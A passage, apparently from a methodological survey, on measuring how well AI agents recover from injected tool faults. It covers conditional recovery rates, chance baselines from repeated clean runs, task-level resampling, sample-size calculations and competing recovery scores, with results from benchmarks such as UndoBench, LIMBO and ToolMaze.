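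Excluding this task from the conditional rate is right, but it hides some harm. With idempotency keys, 36 of the 80 faulted runs on this task produced duplicate effects. In a later experiment with hosted models, where the fault came before the change, every duplicate came from this task. An agent can do damage after a fault on a task it would not have completed anyway, so evaluators should count harmful effects over all runs, including those the conditional rate excludes.

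### What would have happened without the fault

Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same selection problem. Suppose a trial measures how a drug affects patients who relapse during treatment. Comparing the patients who relapsed on the drug with those who relapsed on the placebo can make the drug look worse than it is. If the drug prevents mild relapses, the patients who still relapse on it are the sicker ones.

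In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a solution called principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, whichever one they actually receive. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the analysis can treat this pair of potential results like a characteristic the patient had before the trial, such as age. The treatment can't change a patient's group, so comparisons within a group are fair.

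For an agent, the "patient" is an attempt at a task and the "treatment" is the fault. UndoBench's 2,880 pairs fall into four groups.

| | Faulted run succeeds | Faulted run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 1,124 | 1,282 |
| Clean run fails | 0 | 474 |

The conditional recovery rate is the share of the top row that falls in the left-hand cell. Restricting the analysis to that row is valid because injecting a fault can't change how the agent would have done without one. The same reasoning doesn't justify counting only the faulted runs in which the agent noticed the problem, since noticing is part of its response to the fault. The resulting rate would mix the effect of the fault with differences between runs where agents notice it and runs where they don't.

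The theory also explains why a conditional rate can be sound for one agent but misleading for comparing two. Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Stratum Strategy*, point out that a comparison is a causal effect only if it compares outcomes on the same set of units. When each agent is judged on the tasks it can solve without the fault, the two sets differ. The tasks that both agents can solve correspond to a group that Bornkamp and colleagues describe in drug trials, the patients who would tolerate both treatments.

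An evaluator can run the agent again without the fault to check whether it can solve the task. Doctors can't usually make the equivalent check in a trial, because a patient usually receives only one of the treatments. Nobody can observe which group the patient belongs to, so the analysis depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Bornkamp and colleagues mention that a run-in period before the trial can help to identify the right patients.

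But one clean run doesn't reliably show whether an agent can solve a task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. In UndoBench, the hosted models sometimes succeeded in a faulted run even though the paired clean run had failed. Across both hosted models and all three procedures, this happened in 13 of the 599 pairs whose clean run failed, including 6 of 96 for Gemini 3.8 Flash with idempotency keys. It never happened with the open-weight models, perhaps because all 474 of their clean failures came from four tasks, which suggests stable weaknesses more than bad luck.

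### What UndoBench's rate measures

Even with perfectly matched tasks, a conditional rate depends on everything that affects a run after the fault, including the harness, the tools and when the fault occurs. UndoBench's follow-up experiments show that these factors have very large effects.

The researchers tested how the timing of a connection failure affects recovery in two experiments, using the same retry rule and the same two hosted models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Naive retry recovered 78.44% of the counted runs when the connection failed before the server had changed anything, but 21.48% when it failed after the change. On the 743 pairs that counted in both experiments, the rates were 79.00% and 21.67%, so the difference doesn't come from which runs were counted. Repeating the request is the right response if the server hasn't made the change, but often creates a duplicate if it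 has.

Four of the tasks also allowed a fault in the middle of a change, such as a release that stopped halfway and left a lock file behind. The table shows conditional rates on those four tasks for the two hosted models combined. The last procedure, which the researchers added later, queries the service before repeating a request.

| Recovery procedure | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
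|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0.00% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0.00% | 45.98% |
| EvoUndo-RB1 | 76.68% | 0.00% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

The four procedures perform almost equally when the fault comes before the change, but checking first helps greatly when the fault comes after it. If an evaluator tested only one timing, their conclusion about whether checking matters would depend on which one they chose. The 25.89% success rate for checking first comes entirely from one task, a cloud deployment, where it succeeded in all 80 counted runs. It succeeded in none of the 229 counted runs of the other three tasks.

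Rates of 0% and 100% are common in the main experiment too. With naive retry, the open-weight models recovered in every counted run on three tasks and in none on five others. Only 208 of the 802 counted runs, about a quarter, came from the three tasks where the outcome varied. On the rest, the design of the tool determined the result. For example, repeating a request to redirect web traffic does no harm because it sets the same route again. Repeating a request to send an emergency page sends a second page. If UndoBench had contained more tasks where repeating a request is harmless, the same models would have had a higher conditional rate.

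The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers added support for idempotency keys to all 12 tasks, so that every server could detect and ignore a repeated request. Only three tasks had used a service with this support before. For the same two hosted models, the conditional rate rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, and duplicates disappeared. On the 738 pairs counted both before and after the change, it rose from 33.33% to 98.64%. The rate rose because the servers made repeated requests harmless, not because the models got better at recovery. Of the 21 counted runs that still failed, 17 stopped because the model provider returned invalid responses before the agent called any tools. In the other four, the server blocked the duplicate and the model later produced unusable output.

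In the main experiment, faulted runs averaged 0.86 more tool calls than clean runs but only 0.28 more model calls. This suggests that the harness often repeated a request without calling the model, although some of the gap could arise because a model can request several tool calls at once. When the harness retries on its own, the score reflects its retry rule rather than the model's judgement.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies this division of responsibility using LIMBO, a benchmark that simulates six services and records every effect. When a harness retried failed requests automatically, the share of faulted runs in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness resent requests whose acknowledgments had been lost and duplicated their effects before the model saw any error. Almost all runs still completed the task, so the completion rate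 alone would not have shown the drop.

Gemini 3.8 Flash appears in both benchmarks, and how often it duplicated actions depended heavily on the setting. In UndoBench, it produced duplicates in 65.62% of faulted runs with naive retry. In LIMBO, a simple harness let the model decide whether to retry, and it duplicated 14% of the changes that had taken effect despite returning an error or a timeout, in cases where checking could reveal what had happened. The tasks and faults differ, and LIMBO's instructions explicitly ask for each action to happen exactly once, so the whole gap can't be attributed to retries, but the UndoBench figure alone would not have predicted the LIMBO one.

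LIMBO also shows that the model matters more when the agent can find out what happened by querying the service. In that case, differences between models account for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain, and differences between tools account for 30%. After a plain lost acknowledgment, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs and two weaker ones in 18%. If the original request is still on its way, or the network delivers it twice, the agent can't find out in time by querying. Differences between tools then account for 81% of the explained variation, and differences between models for 8%.

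Three widely used harnesses behaved almost the same as the simple one when running the same models, and the choice among them explained at most 3% of the variation. Popular harnesses may therefore differ little in practice, even though the harm from automatic retries shows that one added rule can change the results completely.

A lost acknowledgment has a further drawback as a test of judgement when it is the only fault. In UndoBench's main setting, the change has always gone through, so an agent that never retries never creates a duplicate. This helped the procedure that checks before retrying. On seven tasks it could not check, so it did not retry, and it recovered in every counted run. If the fault had occurred before the change, not retrying would have left the work undone.

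LIMBO closes this loophole by pairing worlds that look identical to the agent. In both, a request times out with the same message, but the action took place in only one. When the action had not taken place, the agents completed the task in 99% of runs and created duplicates in 0.6%, so the leading models didn't avoid duplicates simply by refusing to retry.

An evaluator who wants a conditional rate to reflect the agent's own skill can combine UndoBench's paired runs with a harness that passes errors to the model without retrying and tools that let the agent check what happened. The evaluator should inject faults both before and after the change, using the same error message, and score each timing separately. If a service gives the agent no way to find out what happened, a low rate is mainly a reason to improve the service.

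## Allowing for chance variation and ceilings

One clean run doesn't reliably show which tasks an agent can solve, so the conditional recovery rate includes some tasks the agent completed partly by luck. The agent will fail some of these in the faulted run even if the fault has no effect.

### A harmless fault and a 75% recovery rate

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with a 0.9 chance of completing each of 50 easier tasks and a 0.3 chance of completing each of 50 harder ones. In the clean runs, it completes 45 of the easier tasks and 15 of the harder ones. An evaluator then repeats those 60 tasks with a fault that has no effect. On average, the agent completes 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 of the easier tasks and 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 of the harder ones, or 45 in total. Its conditional recovery rate is 45/60 = 75%, as though the fault had caused a quarter of the runs to fail.

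In general, let p be the agent's chance of completing a task, which differs between tasks, and let E stand for the average over tasks. One run of a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability E[p], and two independent runs both succeed with probability E[p²]. So:

P(second clean run succeeds | first succeeded) = E[p²] / E[p]

In the example, E[p²] is (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45 and E[p] is 0.6, so their ratio is again 75%. A harmless fault would produce this same conditional recovery rate, so an evaluator who observes 75% can't tell from that figure whether the fault did any damage.

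This baseline depends on the agent's consistency as well as its clean success rate. An agent with a 0.6 chance of completing every task would have a baseline of 60%, while one that always completed the same 60% of tasks and always failed the rest would have a baseline of 100%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If μ is the clean success rate and ρ the intraclass correlation, the baseline equals μ + ρ(1 − μ). Two agents with clean success rates of 60% and correlations of 0.375 and 0.8 have baselines of 75% and 92%, so they would score 17 points apart even if the fault affected neither of them.

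Real agents vary enough for this to matter. In Lee's data, 12.5% of the pairs of model and task succeeded in all three runs and 22.5% had mixed results. It follows that after one success, another run of the same model on the same task succeeded between 63% and 73% of the time. (The exact figure depends on how many of the mixed pairs had two successes rather than one.)

Requiring several successes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, picked customer-service tasks that their agent had completed in four runs out of four. When they reran those tasks without changing anything, the agent completed 92.9%. For tasks they had picked because of failures, the completion rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% in the rerun. They used such reruns as the baseline when deciding whether to keep changes to the agent's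 instructions. Using the original results instead would have reversed 22 of their 60 decisions.

Giving both runs the same random seed, as *UndoBench* does, may not help either. Zhang and colleagues compared same-seed conversations by different versions of their agent. The results correlated at 0.34 to 0.55 overall, because the same tasks were hard for both versions, but within a task the correlation was between −0.09 and 0.07. The simulated customer's first message differed in 59% of the pairs, even though its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was zero.

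*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) also found that agents weren't repeatable at a temperature of zero. The study ran several agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent performs. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview completed 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

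### Comparing faulted runs with clean repeats

The remedy is to run each task at least twice without the fault, using one clean run to select tasks and another as the baseline for the faulted run. The selecting run can't also be the baseline, because a task is selected only if that run succeeds. Suppose the clean repeats succeed on 75% of the selected tasks and the faulted runs on 60%. The fault then lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, not the 40 found by comparing the faulted runs with the selecting runs. Swapping the roles of the two clean runs and averaging the two results makes better use of the data.

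Some published results include the necessary measure, pass^k, which is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. Dividing pass^2 by pass^1 gives the baseline, and larger values of k give an upper limit on it. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, with one harness, had a pass^1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. After one success, the chance that the next four runs also succeed is therefore 15.5 / 34.4 = 45%. Each further success is at least as likely as the one before, because an agent that keeps completing a task is probably good at it. The chance of the first repeat is therefore at most the fourth root of 0.45, which is 82%.

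On the simulated airline tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 77.0% of single runs and in all four runs on 70.0% of tasks, so the limit is 97%. A conditional recovery rate of 80% would be close to perfect for DeepSWE-preview on the repair tasks, but might be a sign of real damage to GPT-5.6 Sol on the airline tasks.

The correction for chance variation can be small. In *UndoBench*'s main experiment, eight of the 12 tasks never failed in a clean run, which implies a baseline of at least 93%. Chance therefore explains very little of the fall to 46.72%.

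### Four faults against a 63.3% baseline

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared runs with faults to repeated runs without them, and this changed its conclusions. The study tested six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Every model attempted 24 tasks twice under each of five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a wrong value. The two Claude models then repeated all of this with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total to 1,920 trials. Each trial stopped after 15 tool calls.

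A trial counted as a recovery if the environment ended in exactly the state that the same model reached in its clean run. Scoring each model against itself is meant to remove general skill from the measure. But two clean runs of a task by the same model matched only 63.3% of the time (95% interval 53.1% to 73.2%).

| Condition | Ended in the same state as a clean run | Loss measured from 100% (points) | Loss measured from clean repeats (points) | Extra steps |
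|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | 36.7 | – | – |
| Wrong value | 60.4% | 39.6 | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 40.4 | 3.7 | 0.53 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 40.8 | 4.1 | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 60.1 | 23.4 | 1.47 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery compared with clean repeats, although all four faults look very harmful when recovery is compared with 100%. The other three drops are small enough to be chance, but this doesn't prove that those faults were harmless. The renamed parameter had a statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for differences between models, and it also added the most steps.

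The measure is based on whether a model's result after a fault matches its result in the clean run. A trial therefore counts as a recovery if the model fails the task in its clean run and fails in the same way after a fault, and as a failure to recover if the model completes the task only after the fault.

Models also differed greatly in consistency. Clean runs agreed 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 41.7% for DeepSeek V3. After a fault, Claude matched its clean runs in 68.3% of trials and DeepSeek V3 in 42.1%, a 26-point gap. Relative to the agreement between its own clean runs, Claude lost 16 points and DeepSeek V3 lost none. This doesn't show that DeepSeek V3 recovers better, because its baseline rests on one pair of clean runs for each of 24 tasks, and when clean runs agree so rarely, a fault has less agreement to disrupt.

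General differences between models can look like the effect of a particular skill, as the study's data on noticing faults show. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the problem (p = 0.004). When the analysis also held the model fixed, the ratio fell to 1.29 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.098). If agents recovered from half of the faults they missed, these ratios would mean they recovered from 60% and 56% of those they noticed. Some of the original association arose because models that noticed more faults also tended to match their clean runs more often. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed 88.2% of faults and DeepSeek V3 82.5%.

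Comparing models within a family also suggests that one behaviour shouldn't be treated as a sign of recovery. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rates were about the same (2.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from 9.3 lower to 4.5 higher). The extra prompt line asking the two Claude models to check every tool result made no detectable difference to how often they noticed faults or recovered.

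### Why more seeds don't replace more tasks

Repeating runs gives a better estimate of how an agent does on the chosen tasks, but not of how it would do on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If two agents, A and B, each run K times on n tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is:

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

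ω² measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure each agent's run-to-run variation. More runs reduce only the last two terms, while more tasks reduce the whole expression.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives an example with 36 tasks and 13 runs of each. When runs of the same task resemble one another, the variance is 1 + 12ρ times what it would be for independent runs, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. This factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. In the worst case, 13 runs of a task gave barely more information than one.

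Treating every run as independent therefore makes results look far too precise. *UndoBench* reports a clean success rate of 80.69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash over 1,440 runs on 12 test tasks. The 95% interval would be about 79% to 83% if those runs were independent, but it is 57% to 99% once we allow for the grouping by task.

To obtain such an interval, an evaluator can resample by task:

1. Draw as many tasks as the study contains, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
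2. For each drawn task, take every run by every agent, both clean and faulted.
3. Recalculate the whole score, including which tasks count as solvable.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Tasks may not be independent. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether advice helps agents finish tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, after a tool fails. The main comparison used nine tasks in three families, such as handling a leak of private information. Advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.33 points compared with a neutral reminder. The p-value was 0.016 when the nine tasks were treated as independent, but 0.25 when only the three families were. This test can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three families, because even if advice had no effect, all three would point the same way 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the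 time. Resampling doesn't solve this, as Gupta warns that with six or nine related tasks it can produce unstable or even zero-width intervals.

### How many tasks a 10-point difference needs

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two agents, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. Miller's formula gives the number of tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / 0.10²

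The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power. Suppose each agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, and the two agents' chances correlate at 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12 and both σ² terms are 1/6. With one faulted run per task, n = 7.85 × (1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 0.01, which rounds up to 328 tasks.

That is enough to compare success after a fault. Comparing how much the fault lowers each agent's success rate is harder, because each drop is a difference between two uncertain rates. The calculation has four run-to-run terms instead of two, one each for the clean and faulted runs of both agents. The table uses the same ω² of 1/12, on the assumption that the difference between the agents' drops varies across tasks as much as the difference in success does.

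| Runs of each kind per task | Tasks needed to compare success after a fault | Tasks needed to compare the cost of the fault | Total runs for the cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 589 | 2,356 |
| 2 | 197 | 328 | 2,624 |
| 4 | 131 | 197 | 3,152 |
| 10 | 92 | 118 | 4,720 |

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed but raises the total number of runs, and at least 66 tasks are needed however many times each is run. If good tasks are expensive to build, running each one four times may be a sensible compromise. If the evaluator counts only tasks that both agents can solve, and these make up 60% of the suite, 197 usable tasks require a suite of about 329.

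A difference between agents in how much a fault lowers performance is what statisticians call an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) points out that, with the same data, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, such as the average difference between the agents over both conditions. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as much data, and detecting one half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as much.

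Under the same assumptions, the difference between GUI-Owl-7B and Gemma-4-31B in AndroidFlux looks much less certain. A study with 65 cases and one run of each kind could reliably detect a difference in performance loss of about 30 points or more, but the observed difference was 14. The larger set of 312 cases could detect a difference of about 14 points or more, even if all the cases were independent, but the observed difference was 6.

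These values are illustrative, and a real study should estimate them from a pilot with several runs per task. Run-to-run variation differs a lot between settings. It makes up two thirds of the variance in the calculation above, while *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that it accounts for about 54% of the variance in its scores.

Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at much smaller requirements. They calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference when an agent's overall score typically varies by 1.5 points between runs. But this calculation treats their 500 tasks as fixed, so it applies to comparing agents on those tasks, not on software repair in general.

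### Floors and ceilings

Even a large study can't separate agents that all succeed or all fail. In later AgentFaultBench experiments, Gupta ran three models on three tasks with two harnesses. The runs covered a clean condition, six recoverable faults, and one fault that revoked a permission the agent needed. The revoked permission made 12 of the 96 runs in each table cell impossible to complete, so the highest possible score is 84. In all three columns, the harness retried some failed operations by itself.

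| Model | Automatic recovery only | With a neutral message | With advice and information about earlier actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 72 | 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

We don't know the outcomes of the two runs that GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have missed, because the model provider's service failed. In the runs with known outcomes, both strong models completed every task that could be completed, so the results don't show which is better at recovery. They also don't show that advice is useless to strong models, because there were no failures for it to prevent. GPT-4o mini had room to improve, and advice raised its score by 10 runs compared with the neutral message.

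Part of this ceiling came from the harness. All three models completed every run with a rate limit, a false verification result or a burst of server errors. In these runs, the harness had retried the operation before the agent received any advice. Only the other three recoverable faults could distinguish the models.

The burst of server errors also shows how a floor can hide harm, because advice can visibly hurt only a model that sometimes succeeds without it. In Gupta's main study, which had no automatic retries, the first three attempts to change anything failed. GPT-4o mini completed none of its 36 runs with the neutral reminder and none with advice, so the advice appeared to have no effect. In a separate study with somewhat different settings, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 17 of 36 such runs with the neutral reminder and none with advice.

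Floors also distort the measured effect of a fault. An agent that completes 10% of tasks without a fault can lose at most 10 percentage points, however badly it recovers. Evaluators should therefore look for tasks that agents usually complete without the fault and sometimes fail with it.

Earlier results can help identify faults of medium difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested ways of choosing a small set of tasks that ranks agents as the full benchmark does. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty was best or tied for best on five of eight benchmarks and almost as good on the other three. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) describes the middle range as tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed. Both papers deal with overall success, but the same approach can be used to choose faults from which other agents recover about half the time. Outcomes on these faults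 also vary most between runs, since p(1 − p) is largest when the recovery probability p is 0.5, so they need more repeats.

The earlier results should come from agents outside the comparison, as they do in *Evaluating More with Less*. If an evaluator picks tasks by the compared agents' own results, those results will move back towards each agent's average in the next run, as Zhang and colleagues' did. Some benchmarks have very few tasks in the middle range, so the evaluator has to change the faults. For example, if every agent recovers, the evaluator can remove automatic retries, and if none does, the evaluator can let the agents check what happened.

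## Turning paired runs into a recovery score

An evaluator can combine an agent's success rates with and without a fault into a recovery score in several ways, which can rank the same agents differently. Suppose agent A completes 90% of tasks in clean runs and 72% with an injected fault, while agent B goes from 50% to 35%. A loses more percentage points than B (18 versus 15) but keeps a larger share of its successes (80% versus 70%).

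### Three ways to compare two rates

If c is an agent's clean success rate and f is its success rate with the fault, the three simplest scores are:

points lost = c − f

share kept = f / c

log-odds lost = ln[c / (1 − c)] − ln[f / (1 − f)]

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A's odds fall from 9 (0.90/0.10) to 2.57 (0.72/0.28), and B's fall from 1 to 0.54. Taking logarithms turns these proportional falls into differences.

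| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Better at recovery | B's success rate if the fault had affected it as it did A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 18 | 15 | B | 32% |
| Share kept | 80% | 70% | A | 40% |
| Log-odds lost | 1.25 | 0.62 | B | 22% |

The rankings differ because each score relies on a different assumption about how the same fault would affect an agent with another clean success rate, as the last column shows. B actually completed 35% of tasks with the fault, which is better than 32% or 22% but worse than 40%.

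An evaluator who compares points lost assumes that a fault causes the same number of extra failures in equally resilient agents. This is reasonable if the fault spoils a fixed set of tasks that both agents can otherwise complete. Points lost is also the most useful figure for estimating how many extra failures a fault will cause in practice. Over 1,000 tasks, the fault adds 180 failures for A and 150 for B.

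The share kept is a better measure if the fault spoils a fixed fraction of the runs that would have succeeded. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), which compares measures of treatment effects, gives Russian roulette as an example of this kind of harm. The game kills one player in six regardless of their health, so in every group, five sixths of those who would have survived without the game still survive. A dropped connection may work similarly if the agent's chance of handling it doesn't depend on the rest of the task.

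The share kept equals the conditional recovery rate if no faulted run succeeds where its paired clean run failed. It also has the same weakness when agents can solve different tasks. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* points out that only the difference in rates separates an effect from the baseline when averaging over a mixed population.

Comparing failure rates gives yet another answer. The fault multiplies A's failure rate by 2.8, from 10% to 28%, and B's by 1.3, from 50% to 65%. But B's failure rate could at most have doubled, because it started at 50%. Ratios of failure rates are therefore a poor way to compare agents whose baseline failure rates differ this much.

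Log-odds suit a fault that makes every task harder by a fixed amount, such as noisy search results throughout the run. They have no floor or ceiling, but they magnify small changes near 100%. An agent that drops from 99% to 97% loses 1.12 log-odds, nearly twice as much as B. The score is undefined if an agent completes every task or none.

Log-odds can also mislead when an evaluator calculates them from averages. Suppose two agents each complete 50% of tasks in clean runs, and a fault lowers both agents' log-odds of success by 1 on every task. One agent has a 50% chance on every task, so its overall rate falls to 27%. The other has a 95% chance on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest, so its overall rate falls only to 45%. Their log-odds losses, calculated from the overall rates, are 1.00 and 0.21. An evaluator using log-odds should therefore fit a model that allows for each task's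 difficulty.

All these scores rank two agents the same way when their clean success rates are equal, so the safest comparison is between agents with similar clean success rates. If the rates aren't similar, the evaluator can test the scores' assumptions in a pilot by injecting the same fault into easier and harder tasks. For example, if each agent keeps about the same share of its successes on both, that supports using that share as the score. The evaluator should choose the score before the main study and publish every agent's success rates with and without the fault. Without evidence about how the fault affects success, the results for A and B don't establish which is better at recovery.

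### A ratio that barely tests the agent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) already use the share kept in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They call it "fault robustness" and calculate it as the success rate with faults divided by the clean success rate, capped at 1. A would score 0.80 and B 0.70. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, gives the same formula.

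Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of raw accuracy but acknowledge that this is only one way to separate reliability from capability. For this metric, the separation works only if faults reduce accuracy proportionally. Most models scored close to the maximum, and the paper concludes that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully.

Another possible explanation is the injection procedure. The program around each tool starts a fault in 20% of calls, but according to its pseudocode, it then tries up to three times to recover, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent has a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault. Even an agent that failed every time it did would keep about 81% of its successes.

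Capping the score at 1 also biases it downward. If a fault has no effect and chance makes the ratio 0.9 in half of all studies and 1.1 in the other half, the capped scores average 0.95. It's better to report the uncapped ratio with an interval.

### Comparing an agent with its peers

With results from many agents, an evaluator can estimate how success under a fault usually varies with clean success, and then see which agents do better than expected. Researchers already do this for image classifiers, which they test on ordinary images and on unfamiliar ones, such as sketches. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, describe the standard method. Applied to agents, it predicts an agent's faulted success rate from its clean rate and subtracts the prediction from the actual rate:

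predicted f = expit(w × logit(c) + b)

residual = f − predicted f

Here logit converts a rate to log-odds and expit converts it back. The evaluator estimates w and b by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of a set of agents. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that a straight line fits image classifiers best on this scale. If w is 1, the fault lowers every agent's predicted log-odds by the same amount, but the data may give a different slope.

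The drawback is that an agent's residual depends on the other agents in the sample. Suppose agent A completes 90% of tasks in clean runs and 72% with the fault, while agent B completes 50% and 35%. If the fitted line predicts that A will complete 80% with the fault and B 30%, their residuals are −8 and +5 points. A line fitted to a different set of agents might predict 65% and 40%, which would change the residuals to +7 and −5 and reverse the ranking, although neither agent has changed.

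If A and B are the only agents, the line passes through both and neither has a residual. In larger samples, the residuals average zero on the log-odds scale, so they can't show that every agent recovers badly. An evaluator should therefore fit the line to many agents outside the comparison, with a wide range of clean success rates. The evaluator also needs to measure those rates precisely, because random error in them flattens the line. A flatter line tends to give strong agents positive residuals even if they recover no better than expected, so the score again partly reflects general skill.

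In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) shows how much the choice can matter in real data. Ponnock trained image classifiers for different lengths of time and measured their accuracy on ordinary and unfamiliar images. The share of accuracy that a model kept on unfamiliar images rose with training time, with a correlation of 0.98. When Ponnock recalculated robustness as a residual, the correlation was negative, from −0.56 to −0.85 depending on which models were used to fit the line. Longer training had improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, but by less than the trend across models predicted. The two methods ranked models with equal ordinary accuracy in the same order.

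The choice of clean test also affects the residual. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on two image collections, ImageNet and YFCC. Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar images from an ImageNet test made the YFCC models look more robust, while predicting it from a YFCC test made the ImageNet models look more robust. Each group did worse on the other's test, which lowered its predicted accuracy and raised its residual.

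They solved this by predicting from both tests at once. In another comparison, with 148 models, this reduced the average residual of ImageNet models on one set of unfamiliar images from 3.9 points to 0.6. For agents, the equivalent mistake would be to predict recovery in web tasks from clean success in coding tasks, because an agent that was unusually good at web tasks would then seem to be good at recovery.

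Residuals are useful when an evaluator has dozens of agents and wants to know which ones recover unusually well for their general skill. They are much less useful for comparing five or six models, as most recovery studies do.

### ToolMaze

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that measures recovery separately instead of deriving it from two success rates. It has 400 tasks that agents complete by calling simulated tools, such as a flight search or a currency converter. Agents attempt each task once without a fault and once with each of four faults, for 2,000 runs per model.

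An explicit fault returns an error message, while an implicit fault returns data in the right format but with an obvious mistake, such as a negative price. Either type can be transient, affecting only one call, or permanent. The fault occurs at a chosen point in the task. If several tools can do the same job, it affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by starting with a different one.

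The recovery rate is the share of runs that recovered among those that encountered the fault. An agent can recover by retrying after a transient fault, switching to another route after a permanent one, or stopping if no route remains. The table shows results for six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that didn't mention failures.

| Model | Clean success | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Implicit transient | Implicit permanent | Average recovery |
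|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 59.7% | 27.7% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 24.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 67.2% | 35.3% | 9.0% | 10.2% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 84.7% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 48.6% | 24.2% | 11.4% | 9.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 77.8% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 78.0% | 28.4% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 29.6% |
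| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5% | 75.1% | 22.9% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 29.5% |

Claude had the highest success rate in clean runs but recovered from explicit transient faults less often than the three Qwen models, which completed little more than half as many tasks in clean runs. No model recovered often from implicit faults.

The benchmark also has a real example of the disagreement between A and B. With an explicit permanent fault, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell from 69.75% to 34.75%, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 42.00% to 18.75%. DeepSeek lost more percentage points (35 against 23) and more log-odds (1.47 against 1.14) but kept a larger share of its successes (50% against 45%). The success rates under the fault include some runs where the agent correctly stopped, so they don't measure quite the same outcome as the clean rates.

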